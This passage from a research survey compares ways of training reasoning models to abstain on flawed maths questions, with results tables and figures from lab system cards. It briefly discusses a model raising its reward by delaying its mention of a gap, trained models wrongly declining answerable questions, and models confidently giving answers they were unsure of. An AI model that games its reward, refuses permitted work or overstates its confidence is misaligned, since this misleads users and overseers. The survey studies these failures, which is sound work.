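| Qwen3-30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 99.3% | 343 | 94.7% | 93.4% | 810 |

Once a trained model detected a gap, it almost always abstained. After training, DeepSeek detected the gap in 88.7% of flawed questions, up from 45.3%. Qwen3 detected it in only 72.9%, the same as with the prompt, and still answered more than a quarter of the flawed questions.

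The opening block seems to matter more than the length term for getting models to abstain once they detect a flaw. Without the length term, DeepSeek abstained after 99.1% of detections and Qwen3 after 96.4%, though their replies to flawed questions were longer, at 522 and 694 tokens respectively.

Gu and colleagues describe the loss on sound questions as mild, but their accuracy column understates it because it excludes questions the model declined to answer. They state this in their appendix, and one intermediate model's correct rate (89.0%) could not otherwise exceed its answer rate (76.8%). Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all sound questions that a model answered correctly. This share fell from about 92% to 80% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 88% for Qwen3. With the prompt, it was about 89% for DeepSeek and 93% for Qwen3.

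Training on flawed questions doesn't have to damage mathematical ability. After plain training, Qwen3 solved two more of 450 olympiad-level problems within eight attempts than before, and DeepSeek solved five more. Qwen3's average response shrank from 44,000 to 34,800 tokens. Gu and colleagues report this test only for plain training, not for Judge-Then-Solve.

### The SURE reward

SURE, short for "sufficiency-aware reasoning efficiency", leaves the form of the trace free and penalises whatever follows the first recognition of a gap. Tsvilodub and colleagues use a second language model to find the first sentence that mentions missing information. If this is sentence k of n, the reward is

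r = 0.5 + 0.5 × acc − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where acc is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. If the first 1,000 tokens contain no such sentence, the last term is zero.

Suppose a model identifies a missing fact in sentence 10 and abstains after 40 sentences. The unnecessary share is 30/40, so the reward is 1 − 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.625. Abstaining after 12 sentences raises it to 0.92. If the model writes 40 sentences and then invents an answer, the reward is 0.125.

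The formula gives a model 0.5 for inventing an answer without ever mentioning the missing fact, four times as much as for inventing one after mentioning it. The reward therefore discourages the mention as well as the extra reasoning. Like the first-recognition measure, it also penalises recovery from a false alarm. A model that wrongly reports a missing fact in sentence 5 of 50, then finds the fact and solves the problem, earns 0.55, barely more than the 0.5 for a wrong answer with no false alarm.

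A model could also raise its reward by delaying the first mention. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that the first mention stayed at about the same point in the 4-billion-parameter models and moved earlier in the 8-billion-parameter model.

They trained three 4-billion-parameter models and one 8-billion-parameter model on questions from AbstentionBench and QuestBench, about 60% of them unanswerable. For comparison, they trained the same models with two simpler rewards. One was accuracy alone, and the other subtracted 0.0001 for every token beyond the first 200 (512 for the larger model).

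| Reward | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| Accuracy and length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

SURE shortened traces by 44% on average and lowered accuracy much less than the plain length penalty did. The paper's abstract gives the average improvement in abstention as 14.7%, but its results section gives 17.5 percentage points, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

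The simpler rewards often produced more abstention. The next table covers the 4-billion-parameter models on AbstentionBench. It reports results on questions that are subjective or assume something false separately from the rest.

| Reward | Abstained, subjective or false premise | Abstained, other flaws | Correct, subjective or false premise | Correct, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 69% | 64% | 72% |
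| Accuracy only | 73% | 85% | 56% | 69% |
| Accuracy and length penalty | 73% | 84% | 57% | 64% |
| SURE | 61% | 77% | 66% | 72% |

The "correct" columns cover answerable questions from the same datasets. SURE gave up some abstention but preserved accuracy on those questions. On a separate set of GSM8K questions, it led to the most abstention for only one of the four models. Its main advantage is that it shortens traces with almost no change in accuracy.

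The researchers also tested whether the 4-billion-parameter models could still reason longer on request. When told the task was very important and asked for detail, SURE models added 354 tokens on unanswerable questions and 134 on answerable ones. Models trained with the length penalty added 103 and 91. SURE models therefore kept more flexibility, but most of their extra reasoning went to questions that more reasoning could not answer.

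### Rewarding a question over a refusal

Tong and colleagues reward a model more for asking for missing information than for abstaining, which neither of the previous methods does. The reward is 1 for asking, 0.6 for a formula containing the unknown, 0.3 for abstaining, −0.3 for an openly stated assumption and −1 for a silent guess. On their test problems, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 after this training, 48.7 after training that rewarded only "I don't know" on flawed questions, and 8.7 after training on answerable questions alone. Abstentions appeared early in training, while formulas and requests for information increased more slowly.

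The lead over plain refusal is small, and the score uses the same five categories as the reward, which favours the new method. The experiments on the mix of training questions are more informative for a developer:

| Share of training questions with a missing premise | Score on flawed questions | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% | 52.6% |

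Going from 30% to 50% raised the score on flawed questions by 9 points and lowered it by about 8 points on each set of sound questions. This is a bad trade-off if few users send flawed questions.

### Training or an external stopping rule?

Training takes much more computation to set up than the uncertainty-phrase rules. Reinforcement learning for Judge-Then-Solve took about eight hours on eight Nvidia H200 processors, or 64 processor-hours, not counting the warm-up. SURE took between 45 and 648 processor-hours, including the judge, although Tsvilodub and colleagues estimate that better settings would have cut the highest figure to about 360. Both methods also need labelled flawed questions, whereas the uncertainty-phrase rules need only their calibration traces.

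Training can make up for the resources it requires by shortening traces on every question. Judge-Then-Solve cut Qwen3's responses by 88% on flawed questions and 70% on sound ones, whereas a rule based on uncertainty phrases is designed not to shorten responses to sound questions. After such training, the average response to a flawed question is under 350 tokens, so a rule that checks every 250 tokens would have little left to cut.

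Only someone who can update a model's weights can use these training methods. A customer of a closed model has to rely on prompts or, where the provider permits it, a stopping rule.

There is little evidence on how well either approach works on new kinds of flaw. Gu and colleagues trained mostly on mathematics and also tested on history, science and medicine, but the test questions had the same flaw, missing information. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained and tested on the same benchmarks. Tong and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the training data. When they replaced their own flawed problems with the same number made by another method of deleting premises, the score on their test fell from 51.7 to 15.4. The phrase rules lost more than half their power on science questions but still stopped few sound ones.

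Training's main weakness seems to be that models decline answerable questions. On Qwen3-4B, the SURE model wrongly declined 18.4% of them. That is lower than the one-third declined with the hidden-state probe that Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried, but far above the 5% limit that Xie and colleagues set for their rules. SURE's abstention accuracy was 83.4%, about four points higher than the probe's.

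The next table applies the measured rates to 1,000 questions, 40 of them ill-posed. The studies used different questions and models, so only large differences mean much. The last row counts halts, which still need a suitable reply.

| Method | Ill-posed questions caught, of 40 | Well-posed questions declined or halted, of 960 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, Qwen3-30B | 26 | 12 |
| Judge-Then-Solve, Qwen3-30B | 29 | 51 |
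| SURE, Qwen3-4B | 33 | 177 |
| Hidden-state probe, Qwen3-4B | 32 | 320 |
| Renewal test, average of 12 models | 28 | 36 |

The prompt does surprisingly well, and developers should try it before paying for training. An external rule is also easier to adjust, because its operator can change the threshold immediately. A trained model's tendency to refuse depends on its rewards and training questions, so changing it usually requires retraining.

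### Effort settings in larger models

The largest model in these training experiments has 30 billion parameters and uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. Developers of much larger models train them to control the length of their reasoning traces, but mostly through effort settings, which adjust length to the user's choice rather than to whether the question has an answer.

Raschka describes several training methods. For Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab states the desired effort in the prompt as a number between 0 and 1 and penalizes each token more when the number is low. Moonshot trains Kimi K3 on simple checkable tasks with a reward of 1 for a correct reply, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for any reply that exceeds its token budget. On a flawed question, this reward would discourage a long search but not a quick guess.

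Fixed budgets can also leave a model unable to benefit from longer reasoning. For the earlier Kimi K2.5, Moonshot therefore alternated between training with a budget and training without one. In a test on another Kimi model, this method cut output length by 25% to 30% with little change in benchmark results.

Training can also prepare a model to answer after its reasoning is stopped externally. To do this, Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on reasoning traces cut at random points, each followed by the original final answer. Unless some of those examples end in abstention, this training could also teach a model to answer flawed questions from incomplete reasoning.

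A trained low-effort setting is better than cutting off a high-effort trace, at least under a tight token limit. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, compared the two for gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on science and general multiple-choice questions. Answers from finished low- or medium-effort traces were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than answers forced from high-effort traces at the same length. At 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from finishing sooner, and unfinished traces differed little between effort settings. High effort could still be more accurate if the model had time to finish.

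### What laboratories report about abstention

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an "adaptive thinking" mode, in which the model adjusts how much it reasons to suit the task, and four effort settings that influence the amount of reasoning. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that higher effort often turns "I don't know" into a wrong answer, but gives no figure.

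Newer models don't always abstain more often than older ones, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. It gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. In tests of Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

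Knowing more facts and declining at the right time are separate abilities. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on a test of factual recall but 15th on a measure of how often models decline instead of answering wrongly. A large model can still be cautious. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview said it was unsure on 55.2% of a deliberately difficult set of factual questions in 12 languages and answered 12.1% wrongly.

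All of these factual questions have answers, so the results concern gaps in a model's knowledge rather than flawed questions. The closest evidence on flawed questions is Yang and Wang's mechanics test, but it doesn't show whether the best models learned to reject impossible problems because they were rewarded for abstaining or because they got better at mechanics.
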